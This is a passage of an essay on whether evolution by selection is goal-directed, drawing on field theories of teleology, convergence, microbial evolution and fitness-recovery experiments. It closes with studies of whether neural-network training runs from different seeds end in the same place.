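2. An external field guides their behaviour. A field is a physical structure that is larger than the thing it guides and surrounds it.
3. The ecology in which a lineage lives is a field of this kind.
4. Convergence shows that lineages reach one end state from many starting points.

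He concludes that a lineage evolving by natural selection is goal-directed in the same sense as a torpedo.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, explain the second premise with a homing torpedo. The noise of the target ship fills the surrounding water, so the torpedo can find a course from any release point and find it again after a current drags it away. The torpedo needs its electronics, but they contain no information about where the ship is. Young sunflowers likewise have the internal machinery to turn from east to west during the day, but they stop doing so in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. Babcock and McShea concede that a system could in principle do without such a field. A car could carry a complete list of steering movements for every possible trip, but a single error would ruin the journey.

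A field must also leave the thing inside it some room to move. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistence and plasticity appear when direction from above is balanced with freedom to wander. Without wandering, there would be no errors to correct. In a lineage, mutation and accidents of birth and death cause the wandering, and selection provides the direction.

McShea's main example is the white-throated rail of Madagascar, which flew to Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean where it probably had no predators. Its descendants could feed and nest on the ground, and flying put them at risk of being blown out to sea. They lost the ability to fly. More than 100,000 years ago the sea covered the atoll and the flightless birds died out. When the atoll emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and lost flight a second time. Flightless rails still live there.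 The palaeontologists Julian Hume and David Martill reconstructed this history in 2019 from a few fossil bones.

McShea counts the two losses of flight as plasticity because the lineage followed the same path twice. He also sees persistence in them, since random variation must often have pushed the population off that path, and the population kept returning to it.

He does not conclude that flightless rails were bound to evolve. On his account, bacteria, mammals and people were not inevitable, because something can be directed at a goal and make no progress toward it. The goal may also be very general. For example, a tendency toward intelligence would not determine whether the result resembled an octopus or an ant. This lack of inevitability does not depend on chance in the laws of physics. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that their account is consistent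 with physical determinism.

### From hallmarks to goals

The argument's first premise, that goal-directed things are persistent and plastic, does not imply that persistent and plastic things are goal-directed. Babcock and McShea call the two properties hallmarks of goal-directedness and deny that they define it. They also present the link with fields as a regularity they have observed in known cases, not as a definition.

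The conclusion also requires the premise that anything persistent and plastic under the guidance of a field is goal-directed. McShea accepts this, even for the marble in the bowl, which he thinks is goal-directed to a low degree. Requiring a physical field still excludes some trends. If all the wolves in a population had legs of the same length, the variation in leg length could only stay the same or increase, because a variance cannot be negative. That trend would occur from any such starting point, but it would follow from arithmetic, and McShea denies that it has a goal. He also excludes trends that arise by chance, such as a run of heads.

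The conclusion that selection is goal-directed is therefore no more surprising than the conclusion that the marble is. McShea accepts that "an ecological field moved the lineage" merely restates "selection moved the lineage", but he thinks this is useful because it shows a structure that selection shares with torpedoes and sunflowers. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, are more cautious about evolution. They name behaviour, embryonic development and wanting as the clear cases of goal-directedness, and mention evolutionary trends only in brackets, with a question mark.

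### Is a lineage a thing, and is its ecology a field?

In the 1970s the philosopher David Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual, not a kind. A species comes into existence and goes extinct, whereas a kind such as gold has no beginning or end. Babcock and McShea rely on this view to treat a species as something that a field can direct.

But a thing that is directed also has to respond more or less as a unit, and a species may not. Grey wolves live in the high Arctic and in the dry scrub of India, where they hunt different prey, and selection on their legs could go in opposite directions in the two places. An interbreeding local population, such as the Aldabra rails, is a better candidate. No individual rail changed, whereas a torpedo itself turns, but this doesn't seem a serious problem, since a thermostat can control a room's temperature, which is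 an average over countless molecules.

The third premise is easy to satisfy, because Babcock and McShea set permissive conditions for a field. Even the wall of a balloon counts as a field for the gas inside it, although the wall affects a molecule only when the molecule hits it. The food, climate, predators, competitors and parasites that affect a species can also form a field. McShea adds that a field must be stable for longer than the thing inside it takes to change. Aldabra meets this condition if it stayed free of predators while the rails were losing flight.

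Selection could not direct a population of identical rails, just as it could not direct wolves with identical legs. Babcock and McShea have a reasonable reply, which is to distinguish external guidance from the internal mechanism that responds to it. Heritable variation would be part of the mechanism, as microphones are in a torpedo, which would get no direction from the noise if they were broken.

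A more serious difficulty arises when a population is its own environment. For example, the advantage of having sons depends on the population's sex ratio, and the success of orange-throated lizards depends on how many blue-throated ones there are. These conditions change exactly as fast as the population does, so McShea's claim that ecological fields are stable wherever selection occurs is too strong. The return of the sex ratio to equality is one of the best examples of persistence in evolution, and no field outside the population guides it.

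Babcock and McShea could answer that the directed thing in such cases is a gene or a family, and that the rest of the population is the field around it. They allow for fields within fields. But then the lineage, which the argument was about, no longer has the goal.

### What counts as a different start

Aldabra's rails are a weak example of plasticity because both times, birds of the same species from the same place landed on the same island. The repeated outcome is evidence that selection reliably produces it from that starting point, but not that selection can reach it from a different one.

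Other flightless birds are better evidence. The dodo was a pigeon, the kakapo of New Zealand is a parrot, and one species of cormorant in the Galápagos cannot fly. These lineages had quite different ancestors, and all lost flight on islands. Selection can therefore produce flightlessness from a fairly wide range of ancestors.

The range also has limits. Sunbirds and drongos share Aldabra with the rails and still fly. Sunbirds feed at flowers and drongos catch insects in the air, so neither could live as a rail does without large changes. McShea accepts that the effect of a field depends on what is in it, since a neon sign attracts drivers to a restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote avoids it. But if the ground-feeding birds on an island evolve toward flightlessness and the rest do not, the end state depends partly on the starting point, which is the opposite of plasticity. In Flint's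 terms, flightlessness has a basin of attraction that includes rails and excludes sunbirds. Measuring how plastic the process is would require counting the island birds that kept the ability to fly as well as those that lost it.

### Gould's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known argument that evolution is not plastic on the largest scale. His book *Wonderful Life* (1989) is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils about 508 million years old. Many of the animals looked unlike anything alive today, and Gould thought nobody present at the time could have predicted which would leave descendants. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to that period and replaying it, and he expected a different outcome each time, almost certainly without humans.

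Simon Conway Morris had described several of the Burgess Shale animals, and Gould praised his work in the book, but Conway Morris came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected many examples of convergence, from camera-like eyes to societies with worker castes, and argued that few ways of life work well and that evolution repeatedly arrives at them. On his view, something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

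A list of convergences does not show how common convergence is, because it leaves out the cases where convergence did not happen. For example, only one group of living animals has an elephant's trunk, and kangaroos do not look much like deer, although both graze. There is also no natural unit for counting traits, so "has eyes" might count as one trait or a hundred.

The philosopher John Beatty showed in 2006 that Gould had used "contingency" in two senses. Sometimes he meant unpredictability, when the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, as with a roulette wheel. At other times he meant dependence, when the outcome would have been different if some earlier state had been different. For example, rain that falls on one side of a mountain ridge may flow predictably to the Atlantic and rain on the other side to the Pacific, so where the water ends up depends on where it fell.

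Dependence is the opposite of plasticity. Unpredictability instead threatens reliability, since an unpredictable process may miss its end state even from a favourable starting point. The losses of flight in pigeons, parrots and cormorants are therefore evidence against dependence, and the two losses on Aldabra are evidence against unpredictability.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that many of Conway Morris's examples do not count against Gould. Two lineages may evolve the same features because they inherited the same way of building a body, and that inheritance may itself be an accident that would not happen again if evolution were rerun. Powell thinks the basic body plans of animals probably are such accidents. He finds stronger evidence of convergence in minds. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives)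 separately evolved complex brains, with very different structures, from ancestors with much simpler nervous systems. If he is right, evolution tends to repeat functions, such as perceiving and acting on the world, rather than the particular structures that perform them.

### Convergence without selection for the trait

Pere Alberch and Emily Gale tested the effect of shared development in 1985. Many species of salamander and frog have lost toes during evolution. Salamanders usually lose the outer toe first, and frogs the inner one. Alberch and Gale treated the limb buds of embryos with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, so that the limbs developed from fewer cells. The treated salamanders tended to lose outer toes and the treated frogs inner ones. The drug did not select among the embryos, so the pattern must come from the way the limbs grow. Selection may well have favoured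 small feet in many of these species, but it need not have favoured the loss of a particular toe.

Convergence can also occur by chance. In 2008 the biologist Tristan Stayton simulated lineages whose traits changed at random, without selection, and often found species that resembled one another more than their ancestors had. This is more likely when there are many species and few traits, because species then have only a few ways to differ.

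Mutation can have a direction too. In the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, copying errors replace the genetic letter C with U more often than expected by chance, so the share of U tends to rise until selection against the damage balances it. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because genomes with too few U's tend toward the same balance wherever they start, and a physical process guides them. By his test, lineages may therefore converge on an end state because mutation, not selection, pushes them toward it. Biologists need separate evidence that a trait helped its bearers reproduce before they can credit selection with the convergence.

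Related lineages may also evolve the same trait through the same old gene variant. Marine sticklebacks, small fish with bony armour plates, have repeatedly colonised freshwater lakes and lost most of the plates. In 2005 Pamela Colosimo and colleagues traced most of these losses to one variant of a single gene. The variant is much older than the lakes, and a few marine fish still carry it. Selection raised its share in one lake after another, but the variant did not arise anew each time.

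### Replaying evolution in flasks

With bacteria, biologists can do on a small scale what Gould could only imagine. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain and kept them in identical flasks with a little glucose for food. Every day someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, and the bacteria divide between six and seven times before the glucose runs out. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later.

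Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Lenski used these populations in 1995 to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history on evolution. They took one bacterium from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, used each to found three new populations, and grew the resulting 36 for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar. A consistent change in the average over all 36 populations suggests adaptation. Differences between sister populations with the same founder are due to chance. Differences between the twelve sets of sisters show that the founder still matters, which is the effect of history.

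The twelve founders had about equal fitness on glucose but differed widely on maltose. After 1,000 generations, those that started with the lowest fitness had improved the most, and the differences had largely disappeared. Chance and history still strongly influenced cell size, which had much less effect on fitness. In the same populations, then, the process was plastic with respect to fitness but much less so with respect to cell size.

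Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues found the same contrast between fitness and genes in 2014. They took 64 closely related strains of yeast that differed in fitness, founded ten populations from each, and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations. Populations from less fit founders gained more fitness, so the differences between strains shrank. But when they sequenced 104 of the evolved yeasts, they found that a founder's genes had little effect on which mutations came next.

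The explanation lies in how mutations combine. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues put the same beneficial mutations into different yeast strains and found that each mutation helped fitter strains less. Since many different mutations behave like this, the rate of improvement depends mostly on how fit a strain already is, and very little on which mutations it carries. The gains shrink as fitness rises, much as a thermostat's corrections shrink as the room warms. But a thermostat has a set temperature, and there is no known fitness level at which the yeast would stop improving. In Lenski's E. coli populations, fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, and a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off. Evolution in a constant environment may therefore reliably increase fitness without ever reaching a final level.

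Evolution can also repeat itself at levels between fitness and single mutations, such as genes and functions. In 2012 Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues reported growing 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C, which is hot for the species. They sequenced one bacterium from each population and found 1,331 mutations, or about 12 per population. Two populations seldom had the same mutation, but they more often had mutations in the same gene, and more often still in genes that work together on the same task. So outcomes repeat best for fitness, fairly well for functions, less well for genes, and worst for exact mutations. How well a trait repeats can fall anywhere in this range, depending on how much the trait matters to fitness and how many mutations can produce it.

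### One population in twelve

The flasks in Lenski's experiment also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use for growth when oxygen is present. Any population that evolved the ability to use it would have a large extra supply of food. None evolved it for more than 30,000 generations. By about generation 31,500, bacteria that could grow on citrate had appeared in one of the twelve populations, which soon became several times as dense as before. The other eleven still could not use citrate after 75,000 generations.

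Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) compared two explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*. The mutation needed to grow on citrate might be extremely rare, in which case the ancestor could have produced it as easily as its descendants. Or an earlier mutation in this population might have made the step possible. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and replayed evolution from each. Of more than 3,200 replays, 17 produced citrate users, and all of these started from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. None of the roughly 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor that they also tested could grow on citrate.

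Both of Beatty's senses of contingency apply here. Citrate use was unpredictable, because even the late bacteria only rarely evolved it. It also depended on what had happened in the population by generation 20,000. All twelve flasks had the same environment, and citrate use was highly advantageous in each. A field theorist would therefore have to say that all twelve populations were in the same field, even though eleven of them did not reach the end state.

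The role of history in the evolution of citrate use depends on the conditions, just as the outcome of competition between Park's beetles depended on temperature and humidity. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept *E. coli* for long periods in cultures where citrate was almost the only food left. They obtained 46 separate mutants that could use it, some within as few as 12 generations. In the earlier experiment, daily transfers to fresh glucose had made this step hard, because a bacterium with only a slight ability to use citrate had little time to benefit from it. A biologist who asks whether selection is plastic with respect to citrate use therefore has to specify the conditions.

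Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos reviewed experiments and field comparisons of this kind in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). They concluded that closely related lineages often evolve in similar ways, particularly in overall performance, but that outcomes are more likely to differ the longer the lineages have been apart. They also noted that the frequency of convergence in nature is hard to measure. If they are right, convergence is most reliable among lineages with similar starting points, where it is the weakest evidence of plasticity.

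### Replicates in the wild

Laboratory flasks are simpler and steadier than natural environments, so field studies of several comparable populations are a useful check. Patrik Nosil and colleagues followed ten populations of a Californian stick insect, each for at least a decade (*Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, 2024). Some of the insects have a white stripe that hides them on narrow leaves, and others have no stripe. In all ten populations, the share of striped insects rose and fell predictably. A field experiment indicated that this happens because each form does better when it is rare, so selection pushes the share back after weather or accidents move it.

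That is good evidence of persistence, and it resembles the sex ratio more than the flightless rail, since the correction comes from the insects' own numbers. It is weaker evidence of plasticity, because all ten populations belong to one species and already have the same variants. Nosil and colleagues found that the origin of new colour forms depended on large rearrangements of DNA, so evolution over longer periods depends partly on which rearrangements happen to arise.

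A much larger experiment used thale cress, a small weed. Xing Wu and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint, *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis thaliana*, that teams had sown the same mixture of seeds in several separate plots in each of more than 30 outdoor gardens across Europe, the Levant and North America. The teams followed the plants for up to five years and sequenced about 70,000 of them. Plots in the same climate changed in parallel, while plots in contrasting climates diverged. In the warm gardens, populations that changed in consistent ways tended to survive, and erratic changes were an early sign of extinction.

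Since every plot began with the same seeds, the experiment tests unpredictability but not dependence. It does show that the end state is specific to a population in a particular climate. Plants from the same seeds evolved in different directions in hot and cold gardens, so no single trait can be the goal of selection in general. Early flowering, for instance, could at most be the end state of selection on this species in certain gardens. A match between trait and environment is a better candidate for the goal, because the surviving plants in both kinds of garden could be getting closer to it even as their traits grew further apart.

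## Recovery of fitness after damage

The thale cress populations started out healthy, so the gardens show where selection takes a population but not whether the population recovers from a setback. Biologists can test that kind of persistence in the laboratory by damaging a population's genome or making its environment harmful, letting it reproduce for many generations, and comparing its fitness with that of the undamaged ancestor. Microbes survive freezing, so the ancestor can often compete directly with its descendants.

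A simple way to reduce a population's fitness is to breed each generation from a single random individual. If that individual carries a harmful mutation, all its descendants inherit it, and there are no healthier competitors to replace them. The experimenter then starts the recovery by letting the population grow large again.

### Reversal and compensation

A population can recover through reversal, which undoes the harmful mutation, or through compensation, in which other mutations make up for the damage while the harmful one remains. Suppose someone opens a window in the room with the thermostat. If the wind blows the window shut, the room warms up, but we learn little about the thermostat. Compensation is more like the heater working harder while the window stays open, which would show persistence in the thermostat.

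We can also learn more about what selection restores from compensation than from reversal. A reversal brings back the old gene, trait and fitness together, so we can't tell from it which of them was the end state.

Compensation is usually more common than reversal, because a reversal requires one particular change to the DNA, whereas many different changes may compensate. *Selective sweeps and parallel mutation in the adaptive recovery from deleterious mutation* (Denver, Howe and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier work in which about 70% of the beneficial mutations in a recovering virus were compensatory, as were about 95% in *Salmonella* recovering fitness lost through antibiotic resistance.

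### Recovery in worms

Estes and Lynch (2003), in *Rapid Fitness Recovery in Mutationally Degraded Lines of Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied lines of a tiny self-fertilising worm that had lost fitness after being bred from one worm per generation. When they kept these lines in large, competitive populations, mean fitness recovered fully in fewer than 80 generations, although some lines recovered only partly. They compared these worms with the ancestor and with parallel lines bred from single worms. The parallel lines served as a control, because selection can hardly act on a line that has one parent per generation.

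Denver and colleagues started five populations from one such line, which had lost nearly half its fitness over 323 generations, and kept each at about 1,000 worms. Within 60 generations all five were about as fit as the original strain. In the three populations that they sequenced, all 68 mutations from the damaging phase were still present, and 28 new ones had spread to every worm or nearly every worm. Most of the new mutations went from undetectable to universal within ten generations, whereas chance alone would take about 4,000 generations on average. Some of the 28 may have spread only because they were in the same worms as a beneficial mutation. The sequencing covered only about 80% of the genome and detected only changes to single DNA letters, so it could have missed the reversal of some other mutation.

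Estes, Phillips and Denver (2011), in *Fitness recovery and compensatory evolution in natural mutant lines of C. elegans*, repeated the experiment with several populations from each of four damaged worm lines. Lines that had recovered the first time did not always do so again.

### Recovery without the missing genes

A cell cannot reverse the deletion of a whole gene, because it has no copy to rebuild it from. Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, started with 187 strains of baker's yeast, each missing one gene and growing at least 10% more slowly than normal. They bred four populations of each strain for about 400 generations, along with 22 populations of undamaged yeast. The damaged populations' growth rate rose by 23% on average, compared with 5% for the undamaged ones.

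The undamaged populations are an essential control, because all yeast may adapt to life in the laboratory. Szamecz and colleagues counted a strain as compensated only if its fitness gain was disproportionately large compared with that of the undamaged populations. By this measure 68% of the strains compensated, but the figure is generous because a strain needed only one successful population out of four.

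They also followed up on one gene, *MDM34*, which helps to move fats between compartments of the cell. When they put the gene back into yeast from four recovered populations, the mutations that had built up during recovery were harmful in three of them. Those mutations had made up for the missing gene and did not improve yeast in general.

How strongly a gain in fitness suggests recovery from damage depends on how much undamaged controls gain. *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions* (2024) reports that bacterial strains missing long stretches of DNA gained 7.9% in fitness on average over about 300 generations. Undamaged bacteria gained almost nothing in one growth medium but 13.4% on average in another, though with so much variation that the change was not significant for any single clone. A gain of 7.9% would be good evidence of compensation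 in the first medium but very weak evidence in the second.

The most drastic damage was to *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with an unusually small genome. Synthetic biologists had cut it from 901 genes to 493, nearly all of them essential. Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, found that this reduced cell had lost 53% of its fitness. They then bred four populations of it for 2,000 generations, and average fitness recovered to 0.998 of the unreduced ancestor's. With so few genes left, one might have expected almost any mutation to be fatal.

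### Bacteria that regained swimming

Selection can also bring back a specific trait. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* swims with flagella, whip-like tails, and a protein called FleQ switches on the genes that build them. *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (Taylor, Mulley and colleagues, 2015) describes bacteria that lacked both the gene for FleQ and a gene for sliding over surfaces, so on soft agar they used up the food around them and began to starve.

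The bacteria regained the ability to swim in two steps, in some cases within 96 hours. The first mutation made another protein, NtrC, overactive. NtrC normally controls genes for taking in nitrogen, but it resembles FleQ enough that large amounts of it weakly switch on the flagellum genes. The second mutation changed NtrC itself, so that it acted more on the flagellum genes and less on the nitrogen genes. As a result, the bacteria lost their normal control over nitrogen, which is toxic in high concentrations to some of the first-step mutants.

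In *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (2026), Taylor and Rice report a limit to this kind of recovery. When they and their colleagues removed NtrC as well as FleQ, a third protein of the same family took over. When they removed that protein too, none of the many populations regained swimming within six weeks.

### Small populations

Population size affects whether and how a population recovers. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of work on φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. In 1999 Christina Burch and Lin Chao took a φ6 clone that had been through a damaging phase and founded populations that passed through a bottleneck of between 10 and 10,000 viruses at each transfer. Populations with wide bottlenecks recovered fast, through mutations with large effects.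 Those with narrow bottlenecks recovered in a series of small steps, because large improvements are rare and a small population seldom contains one. The small steps also suggest that other mutations compensated for the damage, since reversing a single harmful mutation would restore all the fitness lost to it in one step. But if the clone carried several harmful mutations, each small step could have been the reversal of one of them.

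With a bottleneck of one virus, φ6 does not recover, and its fitness declines as harmful mutations accumulate. The geneticist Hermann Muller predicted this for small populations that reproduce without sex, and biologists call the process Muller's ratchet.

The ratchet can stop, however, before the population dies out. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, bred another virus, φX174, at several population sizes, starting from clones of high or low fitness. At sizes of 3 and 10, all six populations from the high-fitness clone declined. Of the four from less fit clones, one improved, two hardly changed and one declined slightly, so the two groups were converging on a similar low fitness. At sizes of 30 and 100, five of six populations became fitter than the high-fitness clone.

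A short calculation explains why the level depends on population size. Let $s$ be the proportion by which a mutation raises or lowers fitness, and $N$ the size of the population. It follows from the formula that Silander and colleagues use that a helpful mutation is more likely to spread to the whole population than an equally large harmful one, by a factor of

$$e^{2(N-1)s}.$$

For $s = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.5 in a population of 3, about 6 in a population of 10, and about 400 million in a population of 100. Fitness stops falling when harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones by this factor. Helpful mutations become more common as fitness falls, because there is more to repair. If every mutation has $s = 0.1$, a population of 3 declines until about 40% of its new mutations are helpful, while a population of 10 stops at about 14%. Both settle below maximum fitness, much as the room with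 the open window settled below 20 °C.

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the population size. In nature, a loss of fitness may also shrink the population, which makes the next harmful mutation more likely to spread. This positive feedback, called mutational meltdown, can end in extinction. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (2026) describes a second feedback loop, "mutational drought", in which a shrinking population produces fewer new beneficial mutations. It concludes that drought contributes more to extinction than meltdown does.

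### Evolutionary rescue

If a change in the environment is severe enough, the population starts to shrink at once and has to adapt before it dies out. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when the population adapts in time. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 bacteria are exposed to a poison that leaves each with 0.8 offspring on average, and that one birth in 100,000 brings a mutation for resistance. About 40,000 more bacteria will be born before the population dies out, and the chance that at least one is resistant is about 33%. If there are 100,000 bacteria at the start, the chance is about 98%. If the poison is stronger and leaves each of the original 10,000 with 0.5 offspring on average, only 10,000 more will be born, and the chance drops to about 10%.

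Experiments support both parts of this picture. *Evolutionary rescue* (2014), a review comparing conservation with medicine, lists starting population size among the main determinants of rescue, citing Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez's work on yeast exposed to high concentrations of salt. In 2013 Haley Lindsey and colleagues exposed hundreds of *E. coli* populations to an antibiotic, raising its concentration at different speeds, and more populations died out when it rose quickly. Some resistant types can evolve only through intermediate stages, which a fast rise kills off.

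*Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) presents a model in which medium-sized populations are more likely to go extinct than smaller or larger ones if the resistant type is slightly harmful before the environment changes. Selection keeps the resistant type rare in a medium-sized population. It may be common by chance in a very small population, and a very large one will probably contain a few copies anyway.

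Rescue is much harder to demonstrate in the wild. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025) points out that a population may rebound because the stress has eased, and that estimating a probability of extinction requires many replicates.

### Which level comes back

These experiments measure fitness against the ancestor's, but the ancestor's level does not act as a reference state for recovering populations, as 20 °C does for the thermostat. The growth rate of the minimal cell rose linearly throughout the 2,000 generations, with no sign of slowing as it approached the ancestral level. The undamaged strain also improved over the same period, so the minimal cell reached that strain's starting level but remained behind its final level. If Moger-Reischer and colleagues had stopped much earlier or continued much longer, the figure would probably not have been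 0.998.

Many of the yeast populations did level off, but this doesn't require a set level either, because improvements become harder to find as fitness rises. Where a population levels off can also depend on its history. Burch and Chao reported in 2000 that φ6 populations founded from two clones of the same ancestor repeatedly ended at two different levels of fitness. Wells wrote in *Can't get there from here*, a news note on the work, that one of the final populations was on average less fit than the clone that founded it.

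Traits often fail to return when fitness does. The deletions shrank the minimal cell from 439 to 305 nanometres across, and it was still about that size after 2,000 generations, while the undamaged strain grew to 811. In most of the eight yeast strains whose gene activity Szamecz and colleagues measured, only 10% to 30% of the genes disturbed by the deletion moved back significantly toward normal. Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, found that a compensated yeast strain also tolerates a different set of further gene losses, with differences across the whole genome. Of the four candidate goals, recovery therefore shows persistence only toward higher mean fitness. A particular trait returns only if fitness depends heavily on it, as fitness on the agar depended on swimming.

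The idea that selection's goal is a match between trait and environment also fits the results fairly well, as long as the environment is the one in which the population recovered. Szamecz and colleagues tested 237 of their evolved populations in 14 other conditions. Fitness had improved in 52% of the combinations of population and condition and declined in 8%, and populations descended from the same damaged strain differed more from one another in these conditions than in the medium where they had evolved. Two strains grew 24% to 26% faster than normal yeast in a salty medium they had not been exposed to during the experiment, which no theory of selection's goals would have predicted.

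Even mean fitness recovers only under certain conditions. In an experiment that Singhal and colleagues describe, Paul Turner and Chao bred φ6 for 250 generations with about five viruses to every bacterium, so that most infected cells contained several. The viruses became better at competing inside a shared cell but did poorly when they infected cells alone, and one of them produced fewer offspring than its ancestor. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and measuring the virus's output would have made an effect of selection look like damage.

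### Damaged and undamaged populations compared

Damaged populations should improve faster than healthy ones even if selection acts just as it did before the damage. Someone climbing a hill in fog might take small steps in random directions and go back whenever a step leads down. At the summit every step leads down, but far below it nearly half lead up. In the yeast, the strains with the worst defects were the most likely to recover. Silander and colleagues estimated that about 16% of new mutations were beneficial in their low-fitness viruses and none in their high-fitness ones, although the typical size of a mutation's effect was about the same in both.

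To show more than this, a population would have to react to the damage itself, as Ashby's homeostat starts to change its settings when a magnet crosses the limit. The evidence from these experiments is against such a reaction. The minimal cell had the same mutation rate as the undamaged strain. Only four of the 187 genes that Szamecz and colleagues studied are known to affect the mutation rate of yeast, and strains without those genes gained no more fitness than the others. New mutations turned up unusually often in genes related to the missing one. When the missing gene coded for part of a group of proteins that work together, a gene for another part had mutated ten times as often as chance would predict. But selection could produce this pattern by keeping the helpful mutations among those that occurred throughout the genome.

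A recovering population has no fixed destination, unlike a torpedo, which returns to a course toward the same ship after a current pushes it aside. The fitness the population reaches depends on its size, its ancestry and the mutations that happen to be available. The population is more like a marble on a long, uneven slope, which keeps rolling downhill after a knock but may come to rest in a different hollow.

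## Whether separate training runs of neural networks end in the same place

Engineers can train the same network repeatedly from different seeds, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the wolf. Each seed gives different initial weights and a different order of examples, so repeated runs test plasticity directly. Engineers can also test persistence by damaging a network partway through training and observing what happens. The results of both tests depend on which end state is specified, because two networks can reach the same loss and still differ in their answers to unfamiliar questions, in how they process an input, or in their weights.

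### Why the weights never match

Identical weights are too strict a standard for deciding whether two training runs ended in the same place, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden units, which are the units between its input and its output. The first unit multiplies the input by 2, and the network multiplies that result by 5. For the second unit, the two weights are 3 and 1. An input of 1 then gives $2 \times 5 + 3 \times 1 = 13$. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the number in all four positions but leaves the output the same for every input. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives $2.5 \times 3 + 2.5 \times 3 = 15$ for the same input, so the averaged network is not equivalent to either.

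Training runs from different seeds practically never end at the same weights, but we learn very little from this because so many sets of weights compute the same thing. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ orderings. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that there is no natural correspondence between the hidden units of different networks.

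### Equal scores, different answers

Separate training runs usually reach similar accuracy on ordinary test data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of a new final layer and in the random batches of examples. On sentences like those in the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

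The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on swapped sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor", but neither follows from the other, so a network that relies on shared words will get such pairs wrong.

This can happen because, if the training data contain few pairs of this kind, a network that uses the shortcut has nearly the same loss as one that attends to word order. SGD corrects only errors that affect the loss, so nothing in the feedback loop pushes the copies toward the same strategy. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that use word order and the copies that use the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. These basins are about equally deep.

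D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their cases, networks that detected eye disease in photographs had similar scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more with the random seed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

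Even ordinary test scores can vary more than McCoy and colleagues found. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger. Most of the smaller network's variation came from the particular questions in the test set. The estimated variation over all possible questions was 0.21 points for the smaller network and 2.08 for the larger.

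These experiments all began with an already trained network. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied the seed from the start of training, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Two runs of the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

Agreement was weaker on individual answers, so two runs can earn the same score by getting rather different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two networks agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two networks would agree on a quarter of multiple-choice questions by chance, this means they agree on about 62%.

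Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds and compared the probabilities the models gave each possible next word. Up to about step 16, all the runs were still near their shared starting point, where every word is about equally likely. By step 256 they had learned how common each word is and had become much more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the context and quickly grew apart. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were approaching the statistics of the same text even while they grew apart.

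The runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they differed more after training than before it.

Separate runs do share some features during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage at which small language models do worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine runs that the paper compares, three with a different seed, three with a different order of data and three with different initial weights. But the lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%.

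### Opinions and refusals

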